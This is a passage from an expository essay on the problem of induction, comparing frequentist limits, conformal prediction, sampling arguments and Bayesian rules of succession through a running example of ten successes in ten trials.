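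Spanos replies that the critics have confused the theorem with a loose description of it. In the mathematics, a probability is a number that a model assigns to a set of outcomes, much as an area is a number assigned to a region of the plane. The theorem follows from Kolmogorov's axioms, so proving it requires no view about what probabilities are in the physical world. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi had defended Bernoulli's version in the same way.

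This shows that the theorem isn't circular, but it doesn't explain what a measure on sets has to do with coins or engines. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that the law explains nothing until the probability function has an empirical meaning. Spanos answers by using a statistical model to connect the mathematics to the data. The simplest model for trials with two outcomes is that they are independent and all have the same probability of success, θ. The investigator treats the record as a "truly typical" product of the process that the model describes, and then tests whether it is. For example, a runs test counts the unbroken stretches of the same outcome. Too few stretches suggest that the probability of success is drifting or that one success makes another more likely. If the record passes such tests, the investigator has empirical grounds for the model, under which the next trial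 has probability θ of success. For Spanos, the "long run" requires only that the process be repeatable in principle, and a computer can simulate the repetitions.

This is a reasonable account of what statisticians do with several hundred results. But they can reject a model for making the data improbable only if they already treat a small probability as a reason not to expect something, which is close to Lindley's complaint. Spanos answers that tests of randomness can rest on non-probabilistic ideas, such as whether a short computer program could generate the recorded results.

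But tests of either kind can do very little with ten successes in ten. A runs test is uninformative because a perfect record has only one possible order. We also can't say whether the record is typical without a value for θ, since ten straight successes are very surprising at a rate of 0.5 and normal at 0.99. Even a model that passes every test has been tested only on trials one to ten. Spanos stresses that models need not be IID and can include trends and dependence between trials. But every such model has some fixed parameters, and a forecaster who applies it to trials eleven to twenty assumes that they will stay fixed.

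### Leibniz's new diseases

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Bernoulli argued about that assumption in *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, while Bernoulli was still working on his book. In October 1703 Bernoulli described his theorem in a letter to Leibniz. He wrote that we know how much more probable a seven is than an eight with two dice because we can count the ways in which each can fall. Nobody can count the ways in which a man of twenty might die before a man of sixty. But if Bernoulli had seen the younger man outlive the older in 1,000 such pairs and die first in 500, he could "safely enough conclude" that the younger man was twice as likely to be the survivor.

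Leibniz replied in December that conditions change. "New diseases continually inundate the human race", he wrote, and records of past deaths, however many, do not limit what may happen in future. He also doubted that a finite record could determine the underlying ratio even if conditions stayed the same. He compared the observed outcomes to observed points on a comet's path, and the underlying ratio to the path itself. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so an astronomer who infers the path from them is assuming that it is a simple curve.

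We can apply his comparison to the running example. One hypothesis sets the success rate at 0.95 for every trial, and another sets it at 0.95 for trials one to ten and 0.2 for all later trials. The record has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%, under both hypotheses, so it is not evidence for one over the other. But the probability of ten more successes is about 60% under the first and about one in ten million under the second.

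In April 1704 Bernoulli answered with the example of an urn that holds twice as many white pebbles as black. He said he could calculate how many draws would make the observed ratio ten, a hundred or a thousand times more likely to fall between 199:100 and 201:100 than outside those limits. He wrote that the human body contains "the tinder of sicknesses" as an urn contains pebbles, and that observation could therefore show in the same way how much nearer to death an old man is than a young one.

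Bernoulli conceded the point about new diseases, however. If sicknesses multiply as time passes, he wrote, "then new observations, in any case, must be set up". He repeated this in the book that Sung translated, saying that anyone who drew conclusions about the time before the Flood from today's observations would go badly wrong, and that if someone changed the pebbles in the urn, one would have to draw again.

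This concession matters for forecasting. Suppose that after 25,550 draws from the urn of 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles, someone secretly adds 5,000 black ones. The chance of drawing white falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The record is still excellent evidence about the old contents. Another 25,550 draws before the change would have improved that evidence, but would not have made the record a better guide to the new contents. New draws would reveal the change, but, as with Cournot's check, they would come too late for today's forecast.

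Bernoulli argued that if five observed points lie on a parabola, the case for a parabola is stronger than with four, because the fifth point excludes infinitely many other curves. But he also conceded that such conjectures would be "quite flimsy and uncertain" unless the true curve were a simple one. He believed it was, since "we see everywhere that nature follows the simplest paths". This belief is close to the uniformity principle, and Bernoulli defended it by the kind of appeal to experience that Hume attacked thirty-five years later.

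That August, Bernoulli compared the unknown ratio of diseases to π, which cannot be written out in full but which Archimedes had shown to lie between 223/71 and 22/7. Leibniz objected in November that a series for π always gets closer to the truth as one continues it, whereas more years of data on disease are not certain to do so. Both still thought records useful, and Leibniz had said in his first reply that an empirical estimate would be "useful and sufficient in practice", even if never perfect.

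### Limits for ten successes in ten

A record of ten successes is more useful if we assume that conditions won't change. Spanos proposes replacing the straight rule, which takes the observed fraction f as the probability, with an estimate that has a margin of error. For 95% confidence, the margin is about 2 times the square root of f(1 − f)/N, where N is the number of trials. After ten successes in ten trials, f is 1 and the margin is zero, so the formula gives the same answer as the straight rule, a probability of 1. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so a short, perfect record needs an exact method.

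In the exact method, we calculate the probability of ten successes in ten IID trials for each possible failure rate q, and keep the rates for which this probability is at least 5%. The highest rate we keep satisfies (1 − q)^10 = 0.05, which gives q = 0.259. This is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, and the corresponding lower limit on the success rate is 0.741.

These limits hardly constrain the forecast. The probability of ten more successes is 0.741^10, or 5%, if the success rate is 0.741, and 100% if the rate is 1. So the 95% confidence range for that probability runs from 5% to 100%.

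We can also compare the two series directly, without using the rate. We assume only that the twenty trials are exchangeable, which means that if exactly K of them fail, every way of placing the K failures among the twenty positions is equally probable. The probability that the first ten trials contain no failures is then the number of ways of choosing ten trials from the 20 − K successes, divided by the number of ways of choosing ten from all twenty. For K = 4 this is 8,008/184,756, or 0.043.

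| Failures in all twenty trials | Probability of no failure in the first ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% |

If four or more of the twenty trials were failures, the first ten would all be successes less than 5% of the time. A statistician who sees ten successes in the first ten trials and accepts a 5% risk of error therefore predicts at least seven successes in the next ten, but cannot predict ten.

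Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, sets out the general method behind such predictions. Before seeing any data, the statistician picks a set of complete series that has a probability of at most 5% under every distribution the assumption allows, and predicts that the actual series will not be in it. The early results then rule out any continuation that would put the series in this set, and the remaining continuations form the prediction. In our example, the set consists of series with unusually few failures in the first half, given the total. If one of the first ten has failed, the same method gives a prediction of at most five failures in the next ten.

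Suppose the statistician still predicts ten more successes after a perfect first half. If exactly one of the twenty trials fails, there is a 50% chance that the failure is in the second half, which makes the prediction false. The guarantee therefore falls to 50% under exchangeability. It is 75% if the trials are IID, because the probability of a perfect first half followed by an imperfect second half is then at most 25%.

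All these percentages are coverages. A procedure's coverage is the proportion of repeated uses in which its interval or set contains the true result. Here, one use consists of ten trials, a prediction and ten more trials. Over many such uses, the procedure's limits are guaranteed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the prediction has a 95% probability of being right after this particular record. The next table shows the difference for IID trials with various success rates.

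| Success rate | Pairs with a perfect first series | Proportion of those pairs with four or more failures in the second series | Proportion of all pairs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

When a fair coin gives ten successes in a row, the resulting prediction of at most three failures is wrong more than four-fifths of the time. The procedure still keeps its coverage, because a fair coin produces such a record in only one of 1,024 series on average. But someone who has just seen ten successes needs the figure in the third column, which ranges from about 1% to 83% depending on a success rate they don't know. To combine these figures into one probability, they would need probabilities for the success rates themselves.

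### Prediction by ranks

The same reasoning applies to measurements. Suppose an engineer times how long an engine takes to reach full thrust in nineteen firings, and wants to predict the time for the twentieth. If the twenty times are exchangeable and no two are equal, each is as likely as any other to be the longest. The new time exceeds the other nineteen with probability 1/20, so the prediction "no longer than the longest so far" has 95% coverage. The engineer doesn't need to assume anything else about how the times are distributed.

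Conformal prediction, a popular method in machine learning, generalises this argument. The forecaster chooses a score for how unusual a result is, such as its distance from a trained model's prediction. For each candidate value of the new result, the forecaster calculates the scores of the candidate and the earlier results. The candidate's p-value is the share of these scores, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. The prediction set contains every candidate whose p-value is above the chosen error rate. If the results are exchangeable, the set contains the true result with probability at least one minus the error rate, even if the model predicts poorly.

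For the eleventh trial of the running example, we can give a failure a score of 1 and a success a score of 0. A failure would be the only one of the eleven results with a score of 1, so its p-value is 1/11, or about 9%. At an error rate of 5%, the prediction set therefore contains both success and failure, so it rules out neither. At 10%, it contains only success. The engineer would need nineteen straight successes to exclude failure at the 5% level. Vovk notes that conformal prediction cannot exclude any outcome at an error rate below 1/N, where N is the number of results including the new one.

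Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, concluded that conformal prediction sets cannot generally serve as a substitute for Bayesian probabilities. They trace the idea behind these sets to Harold Jeffreys, who in 1939 considered how to predict a third observation from two. Jeffreys assigned a probability of 1/3 to each of the three possibilities, that it would fall below both, between them or above both. Bruce Hill later extended the rule to n observations by assigning a probability of 1/(n + 1) to each of the n + 1 gaps into which they divide the line. Fisher objected that Jeffreys's figures made sense only as frequencies over hypothetical repetitions, not as degrees of belief.

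A simple case supports Fisher. Suppose the three observations are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Over many triples, the third number falls between the other two one time in three. But if the first two numbers are 0.50 and 0.51, the probability that the third falls between them is 0.01. The 1/3 is an average over close and distant pairs, and anyone using it to predict the third number can already see how far apart the first two are.

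Datta and colleagues proved that no ordinary probability distribution over endless exchangeable series has Hill's 1/(n + 1) as its conditional probabilities after every record. In an ordinary distribution, the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Anyone who treats Hill's figures as betting odds is open to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. The collection may have to be endless, in which case no bookmaker could exploit the mistake, but it still shows that the figures are inconsistent as one person's beliefs.

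Datta and colleagues found a more practical problem when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an engine's times vary more in cold weather than in warm, and the engineer sets one margin of error from tests done mostly in summer. The margin will be too narrow in winter, even if the engine behaves exactly as before at each temperature. Datta and colleagues recommend conformal sets as a final check on a forecast, and a full probability model when someone has to update the forecast or combine it with other information.

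### Williams's counting argument

These predictions assume exchangeability, and Hume would have asked what justifies that assumption. In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), Donald Williams argued that reasoning alone can justify inferences from samples. David Stove revived and improved the argument in 1986, and *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) defends it.

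The argument begins with a barrel of 100 balls, 99 of them red. Someone who knows this and nothing else relevant should be 99% confident that the next ball drawn will be red. In the vast majority of possible samples of 1,000 ravens, the proportion of black ravens is close to the proportion in the whole raven population. This is mathematically true whatever that proportion is and however large the population, as long as it is finite. Observing 1,000 ravens is therefore like drawing one sample from a barrel of samples, nearly all of which closely match the population. If 95% of the observed ravens are black, we should be highly confident that roughly 95% of all ravens are.

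*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* reconstructs Stove's version with samples of 250,000, at least 99% of which have a proportion within 0.01 of the population's. Ten trials are too few for such a close match, but the same counting applies. If four of twenty trials fail, only 4.3% of the possible ten-trial samples contain no failures. That percentage is the probability of getting such a sample only if every sample is equally likely to be the one we observe.

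Critics made this objection from the start. In 1948 Alice Ambrose wrote that we would need assurance that any sample was as likely to be drawn as any other. Marcus Giaquinto later imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places and are hard to spot. The samples people actually collect would then be unrepresentative, even though most possible large samples would be representative. Bipin Indurkhya argued that an inference about ravens from 8000 BC to AD 12000 would need a sample that included ravens from the whole period, but nobody can observe future ravens.

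In the running example, there are 184,756 possible samples of ten from the twenty trials. After ten trials, the experimenter could have observed only one of them, because every other sample includes at least one trial that hasn't happened yet. The first ten trials are therefore not a random sample of all twenty.

Campbell and Franklin reply that we don't need to know that a sample is random, only to have no reason to think it unrepresentative. If someone decides to take ball number 85 from the barrel, this method would produce the same ball every time, but a person with no information about that ball's colour should still be 99% confident that it is red. They also argue that we have no grounds from pure reasoning for thinking that samples from one short period are especially likely to mislead. If experience gives us such grounds, as with animal colours or voting, we should lower our confidence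 accordingly.

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* contains a test of this reply. An urn holds 999 white balls in one compartment and one black ball in another. Someone who knows they are about to draw from the black ball's compartment should not be 99.9% confident of drawing a white ball. Now suppose that each ball has a different number, and that somebody chose the black ball's number at random. Each number is now equally likely to be drawn, but the drawer should still expect the black ball. So the balls must be equally likely to be drawn as sorted by colour, and not just as identified by labels unrelated to colour.

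Past and future trials are like separate compartments of the urn, and all our observations come from past trials. Campbell and Franklin could fairly answer that, unlike the person at the urn, we don't know that the failures are concentrated among future trials. The dispute is then about whether not knowing this justifies treating every arrangement of the failures among past and future trials as equally probable.

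Even if it does, that isn't enough for a forecast. We could also be even-handed by giving the same probability to each of the 1,048,576 possible results of the twenty trials. This treats all placements of a given number of failures as equally probable, as the critics demand. But it makes past trials irrelevant, so after ten successes the probability of ten more is still 1/1024. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, notes that Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic of induction, rejected an even distribution of this kind because it rules out learning from experience. Williams's premise that most large samples match their population remains true on this distribution, but the conclusion he wanted doesn't follow, because someone who sees 1,000 straight successes has to conclude that theirs is one of the rare samples that don't match.

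The step from 99 red balls in 100 to 99% confidence about the next ball is also hard to turn into a general rule. Williamson considers the rule of using the frequency in the narrowest class for which we have figures. Suppose that 17% of all 21-year-olds get a cough in a given year, and 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. If we know only that Cheesewright is 21, the rule gives a probability of 0.17 that he will get a cough. If we learn that he has tuberculosis, it gives 0.97. If we learn that he doesn't, and have no figures for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis, it gives 0.17 again. But the initial probability has to be a weighted average of the probabilities in the two cases, so it can be 0.17 only if we were already certain that he didn't have tuberculosis. Williamson concludes that the rule doesn't fit standard Bayesian or logical theories of probability, and defends a non-standard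 Bayesian theory instead.

Random sampling supports a prediction when someone actually carries it out. Suppose a factory has built twenty engines, each of which either works or doesn't, and an inspector picks ten by lot and test-fires them. All ten work. Every set of ten had the same chance of selection, whichever engines work, so the inspector can predict with 95% coverage that at most three of the other ten are duds, without assuming anything about how the factory built them. Vovk remarks that exchangeability is easy to achieve in practice, because we can put the data in random order. But random selection only accounts for differences between the engines themselves. The weather, the fuel and the wear on the test stand may all change between this week's firings and next week's, and nobody can randomize the order of the weeks.

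## Bayesian prediction and its dependence on the prior

If we had a probability for each possible success rate, we could calculate a forecast for the next ten trials. Bayesian forecasters assume such probabilities as a prior, update them on the record, and average the forecasts that the different rates imply. This gives a definite number that depends on both the prior and the record.

### From prior to forecast

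Suppose a bag holds three coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Someone draws one coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The prior is 1/3 for each coin. The probability of ten heads is 0.1% for the first coin, 10.7% for the second and 34.9% for the third. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply each coin's prior by its probability of ten heads, then rescale the three products to add up to 1. The resulting posterior probabilities are 0.2%, 23.5% and 76.3%. To find the probability of ten more heads, we multiply each coin's posterior by its probability of ten heads and add the results, which gives 29%.

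In most experiments the rate p could be any number from 0 to 1, so the prior is a curve, and the probability that p lies in some range is the area under the curve over that range. The most convenient curves are the beta distributions, whose height at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), where a and b are positive numbers. If a and b are both 1, the curve is flat, which is the uniform prior that Laplace used.

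After r successes in N trials, we multiply the height of the curve at each p by p^r × (1 − p)^(N − r), which is proportional to the probability of that record if the rate is p. The new curve is also a beta distribution, with the r successes added to a and the N − r failures added to b.

For the next M trials, we average the IID probability of s successes over the new curve. The result is the beta-binomial formula:

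(number of ways of choosing s trials from M) × B(a + r + s, b + N − r + M − s) / B(a + r, b + N − r)

Here B(x, y) is the area under the curve p^(x − 1) × (1 − p)^(y − 1) between p = 0 and p = 1. When x and y are positive whole numbers, it equals (x − 1)! × (y − 1)! / (x + y − 1)!.

In the running example with a uniform prior, the probability of ten more successes is B(21, 1)/B(11, 1) = (1/21)/(1/11) = 11/21.

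| Successes in the next ten trials | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% |
| 9 | 26.2% |
| 8 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 2.3% |
| 5 or fewer | 1.2% |

For anyone who accepts the uniform prior, the probability of at least seven successes given this record is 96.5%. The coverage argument also led to a prediction of at least seven, but its 95% was the rate at which such predictions are correct over many repeated uses.

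For a single further trial the formula reduces to (a + r)/(a + b + N), which is 11/12 here. Each further success is more evidence for a high rate, so the probability of success rises from 11/12 on the eleventh trial to 12/13 on the twelfth if the eleventh succeeds, and so on up to 20/21 on the twentieth. The probability that all ten further trials succeed is the product of these fractions, which cancels to 11/21, or about 52%. Raising 11/12 to the tenth power gives 42%, which is too low because it ignores the evidence from each further success. In *Bayes' Ball Statistics*, Lynn admits to having made this mistake.

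### Why averaging spreads the forecast

Suppose instead that seven of the first ten trials succeeded. A forecaster who treats 0.7 as the known rate expects seven successes in the next ten, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 1.45. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior expects 6.67 successes, with a standard deviation of 1.94.

The extra spread comes from uncertainty about the rate. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 3.76 under the uniform prior. Of this, 2.05 is the average chance variation that would remain if we knew the rate, and the other 1.71 comes from not knowing it. Extreme results are therefore more probable than at a known rate of 0.7. The probability of ten successes is 5.5% instead of 2.8%, and that of three or fewer is 6.3% instead of 1.1%.

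The difference is much larger in a long series. Over the next 1,000 trials, the standard deviation is 14.5 if the rate is known to be 0.7 and about 132 with the uniform prior. Chance variation partly cancels over many trials, but a mistake about the rate affects every trial in the same direction. Anyone who puts the observed fraction into the IID formula is therefore far too confident about long series.

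### Bayes, Price and Laplace

Richard Price sent *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, by his late friend Thomas Bayes, to the Royal Society in 1763. The essay describes a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to come to rest anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, then throws a second ball several times and counts a success each time it stops on a chosen side of the line. The line's position fixes the success rate, and every position is equally probable, so the uniform prior here describes a physical process. Bayes showed how to use the counts to find the probability that the rate lies between any two values.

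Bayes then had to explain why the same calculation should apply to an event we know nothing about. He argued that we have no reason to think it should "rather happen any one possible number of times than another". On his table, every number of successes from 0 to N has the same probability, 1/(N + 1), before the first ball is thrown. He therefore proposed treating the unknown event as if a ball thrown on the table had fixed its rate.

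In an appendix, Price considered an event that had happened ten times without failing. He calculated that there is about an even chance that its probability lies between 2/3 and 16/17. He also imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun come back after its first disappearance. After one return, the odds are three to one that a further return is more likely than not, and these odds roughly double with each return. After ten successes, the same formula gives odds of 2,047 to one that the rate is above one-half. Those odds are compatible with a probability of only 52% for ten more successes, because the rate could be above one-half but still low enough, such as 0.8, to make ten successes in a row unlikely.

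Price may have had Hume in mind, since Hume had written that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Bayes may have been thinking of Hume too. Zabell points to a notebook that dates some of Bayes's results to between 1746 and 1749, around the time Hume published his second account of induction.

Laplace reached similar results in a 1774 memoir, apparently without knowing of Bayes's essay. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read presentation of the method. What is now called Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a probability of success of (r + 1)/(N + 2) after r successes in N trials. Laplace applied the rule to sunrises in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214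 to one.

Laplace immediately qualified this bet, which critics have ridiculed ever since. As Zabell stresses, he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who knows what regulates the days and seasons. Price had made a similar point, warning that his deductions assumed "a previous total ignorance of nature". The rule was for someone who knows only how many times an event has happened, not for an engineer who has read the engine's design documents.

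The rule also works for a finite population. Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Sur les probabilités* (1796), asked what to expect from new draws out of an urn when the earlier tickets are not put back. If every possible composition of the urn is equally probable beforehand, the answer is the same as Laplace's, however many tickets the urn holds. For example, an inspector picks ten of a factory's twenty engines by lot and finds that all ten work. If every number of working engines from 0 to 20 was equally probable beforehand, the probability that the other ten all work is again 11/21.

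### Johnson's postulate and Carnap's continuum

The uniform prior belongs to a larger family, in which the probability of success on the next trial is

(r + λ/2)/(N + λ).

The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly the forecaster holds to a starting probability of one-half. It has the same effect as adding λ imaginary trials to the record, half of them successes. The beta distribution's parameters a and b both equal λ/2, so Laplace's rule is the case λ = 2.

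The Cambridge philosopher William Ernest Johnson found an argument for this family that doesn't start from a prior over rates. In 1924 he had assumed, much as Bayes had, that all proportions of outcomes were equally probable, but he became dissatisfied with this assumption and replaced it with what is now called the sufficientness postulate, published posthumously in 1932. Under this postulate, the probability of a given type of outcome on the next trial depends only on how many trials there have been and how many of them had that outcome, not on how the other trials were divided among the other types.

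*W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell 1984) filled the gaps in Johnson's proof. Suppose there are three types of outcome, red, white and blue, and we change one trial in the record from white to red. The number of blues does not change, so by the postulate neither does the probability of blue on the next trial. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so red gains what white loses. We can repeat this with any number of whites, because blue can make up the rest of the trials, so every additional red must raise the probability of red by the same amount. If the trials are also exchangeable and no record is impossible, the probability of each type must be (n + k)/(N + K), where n is the type's count, N is the number of trials so far, k is a constant for that type and K is the sum of these constants. If all the types are treated alike and the series could go on for ever, the only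 other possibility is that the trials are independent and the record makes no difference.

The proof doesn't work when there are only two types, such as success and failure. The number of successes then determines the number of failures, so the postulate adds no constraint, and the straight line has to be an extra assumption.

The constants can also be negative if the series must end. They are negative when we draw from an urn without putting the balls back, because each white ball drawn makes white less probable on the next draw.

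Rudolf Carnap later arrived at the same family without knowing of Johnson's work, and in 1952 he called it the continuum of inductive methods. In the running example, members of this family give very different forecasts.

| λ | Success on the eleventh trial | Success on all of the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.712 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.098 |
| Infinite | 0.500 | 1/1024 |

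Setting λ = 0 gives the straight rule. A forecaster who used it from the beginning would be certain after a single success that every later trial would succeed. The only even-handed prior that fits this behaviour puts half its probability on a rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1, like the hidden switch. Johnson's proof excludes this prior because it gives probability zero to any record containing both a success and a failure.

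At the other extreme, an infinite λ puts the whole prior on a rate of exactly one-half. This gives every sequence of outcomes the same probability. Carnap rejected this assignment because it rules out learning from experience. Someone who holds this prior is as certain about the rate as a person who knows that a coin is fair, although the prior may look like the most impartial one.

The uniform prior avoids this by making some sequences more probable than others. It gives each possible number of successes in twenty trials a probability of 1/21. Only one sequence has twenty successes, so its probability is 1/21, while the 1/21 for ten successes is divided among 184,756 sequences. Twenty straight successes are therefore about 50,000 times as probable as they would be if all sequences were equally probable. The forecaster can learn from ten straight successes because the prior already gave long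 runs of the same result a higher probability.

### Laws and Jeffreys's remedy

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next M trials all succeed after N straight successes is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). After ten successes, this is 52% for the next ten trials, 10% for the next hundred and 1% for the next thousand. The probability tends to zero as M grows, so the probability that every future trial succeeds is zero, however long the record. Even for the sun, Zabell calculates from Laplace's figures that the probability of it rising every day for another 4,000 years is only 56%.

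Price, Laplace and the English logician Augustus De Morgan accepted this result and thought that no finite experience could make it probable that a regularity would last forever. But many people believe laws of nature on finite evidence, and when the philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to the problem in 1918, others saw it as a serious setback for the whole approach.

A flat prior curve has no area above a single point, so the prior probability that the rate is exactly 1 is zero, and updating cannot make it positive. Within a year or so of Broad's paper, Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch saw that a forecaster could avoid this by reserving some of the prior probability for a rate of exactly 1. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, credit the first specific rule of this kind to the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane in 1932. Jeffreys proposed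 a similar rule for finite populations a year later.

In the simplest version, half the prior goes on the law that every trial succeeds, and the other half is spread uniformly over the possible rates. The law gives ten successes in ten trials a probability of 1, while the uniform alternative gives them a probability of 1/11. The odds on the law therefore rise from even to 11 to 1, and its probability becomes 11/12. If the law is true, the next ten trials are certain to succeed. If it is false, they all succeed with probability 11/21, as before. The forecast is

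11/12 × 1 + 1/12 × 11/21 = 242/252, or 0.960.

The probability that all future trials succeed is at least 11/12, instead of zero. The probability that the next trial fails drops from 1/12 to 1/144. A single failure would refute the law, and the forecaster would go back to Laplace's rule.

The lump of probability has to go on the series in which every trial succeeds, not just on a limiting frequency of 1, which allows exceptions. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate this with the prime numbers. The frequency of primes among the whole numbers tends to zero, but the law "no number is prime" would have infinitely many exceptions.

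Zabell defends the remedy by arguing that a prior of zero means being certain that the law is false before seeing any evidence, rather than being neutral about it. This is a good reason to give the law some probability, but not a reason to choose any particular value. If the law starts with a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/2, ten successes raise it only to 1/10, and the forecast for the next ten is 57%. If we instead divide the law's initial 1/2 equally between "every trial succeeds" and "every trial fails", a variant that Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider, the forecast is 93%. Most of the difference between 52% and 96% therefore comes from the forecaster's choice of prior.

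### Objections to the uniform prior

The uniform prior rests on the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. George Boole in 1854 and Johannes von Kries in 1886 were among its most effective critics. The main difficulty is that the resulting probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities.

In the running example, we could treat each block of ten trials as a single trial that succeeds if all ten do. If we know nothing about how often blocks succeed, we might assume that every success rate for blocks is equally probable. We have seen one block, and it succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives the next block a probability of 2/3. The same rule gave 11/21 when we applied it to the individual trials, although we used the same record and assumed the same ignorance.

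Splitting failure into separate types has a larger effect. Suppose the engine can fail because the ignition doesn't work or because the fuel line is blocked. There are now three types of outcome instead of two, and after r successes in N trials, the corresponding version of Laplace's rule gives success a probability of (r + 1)/(N + 3) on the next trial. After ten successes in ten trials, the probability of ten more is 2/7, or 29%. The probability has nearly halved only because we described the engine's failures in more detail.

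These rules also require a complete list of outcomes. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, considers what to do when a new kind of outcome may turn up, as when a naturalist finds an unknown species. De Morgan had proposed modifying Laplace's model for this case in 1838. A forecaster who only wants to know whether the engine will fire can count all unforeseen outcomes as "failure", but must then justify treating success and that mixed category alike.

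Defenders of the principle of indifference often replied that the problem cases weren't cases of complete ignorance. John Maynard Keynes took this reply to its extreme by asking whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one-half for people who know no Arabic. Anyone who understands what "the engine fires" means already knows something about engines, so a rule that requires complete ignorance would hardly ever apply.

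Bayes's own argument for a uniform prior over rates is better than the usual one, because he assigned equal probabilities to the possible numbers of successes, which we can observe, and not to the rates. Only a uniform prior over rates makes these numbers equally probable for every number of trials. But we also have no reason to expect one sequence of successes and failures more than another, and assigning equal probabilities to sequences gives a prior under which past outcomes do not change the probability of success on the next trial. Ignorance alone does not determine which of the two priors to use.

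### Information, convention or opinion

One response is to base the prior on what we know. Karl Pearson and the economist Francis Edgeworth argued that experience often makes a uniform prior approximately right. In the 1880s and 1890s the actuary G. F. Hardy and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth proposed beta distributions to represent other states of knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that engines of the same make have fired successfully in 95 of 100 tests, and gives each of those tests the same weight as a test of the present engine. A suitable beta prior has a = 95 and b = 5. After ten successes with the present engine, the probability of ten more is then 64%.

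This is the most persuasive defence of a prior, and the philosopher John Norton goes further, arguing that only facts about the particular case can justify one. But the engineer has to decide which other engines to count and how much weight to give them, so choosing a and b still involves choosing a reference class. If the present engine came from a new factory, the hundred tests might deserve only a tenth of the weight. The prior would then have a = 9.5 and b = 0.5, and the forecast would be 81%.

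Others treat the prior as a convention. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe even odds on a law as a default that anyone can easily change, and Carnap likewise left λ for the user to choose. A shared convention helps in comparing results, because two laboratories that use the same prior will differ only where their data differ. But a convention isn't evidence about an engine. If the engineers all agree to use λ = 2, they will all forecast 52%, and their agreement will not change how likely ten more successes are.

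For subjectivists such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a prior is a statement of personal opinion. Zabell takes this view and says that the only satisfactory version of the principle of indifference is that alternatives are equally probable "when we judge them to be so". The paradoxes then lose their force, because a person may hold a uniform opinion about single trials or about blocks but cannot consistently hold both. However, the calculation no longer gives everyone the same probability. After ten successes, one person can say 52% and another 96% without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

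### How far the data wash out the prior

Subjectivists often answer that such disagreements fade as evidence accumulates. If 70% of trials succeed, the evidence increasingly favours a rate of 0.7 over a rate of 0.5. After seven successes in ten trials, the record is 2.3 times as probable at a rate of 0.7 as at 0.5. After 70 in 100 the factor is about 3,700, and after 700 in 1,000 it is more than 10^35. Someone who initially thought 0.5 a thousand times as probable as 0.7 would favour 0.7 after the 100 trials.

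The same thing happens for every pair of rates. As the record grows, the posterior concentrates around the observed fraction, almost regardless of the prior. The main condition is that the prior gives some probability to every range of rates around the true one, however narrow, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

The next table gives the probability of ten more successes after perfect records of different lengths.

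| Prior | After 10 successes | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 71.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| λ = 2 (uniform) | 52.4% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| λ = 10 | 9.8% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| λ = 100 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 62.9% |
| Half on a rate of exactly 1, half uniform | 96.0% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.9, nothing above | 18.3% | 31.7% | 34.5% |
| Infinite λ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first five priors give some probability to every range of rates, and their forecasts converge as trials accumulate. But the forecasts are still far apart after 100 trials, and the one with λ = 100 needs many thousands of successes to get close to the others. The last two priors exclude rates near 1, so their forecasts will never exceed 0.9^10, or about 35%, in one case and 1/1024 in the other. The prior matters most in the first column, which shows the forecasts after only ten results.

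The convergence in the table also requires a fixed number of future trials. In the running example, the forecast covers as many trials as the record. If we keep that proportion and ask for the probability of N more successes after N straight successes, the priors give different answers however large N is. As N grows, the probability tends to 71% for λ = 1, 50% for λ = 2 and 3% for λ = 10, while with half the prior on a rate of exactly 1 it tends to 100%. After a million straight successes, a failure rate of one in a million is still plausible, and another million trials would probably include a failure at that rate. The record doesn't determine how much probability to give such small failure rates, so the answer still depends on the prior.

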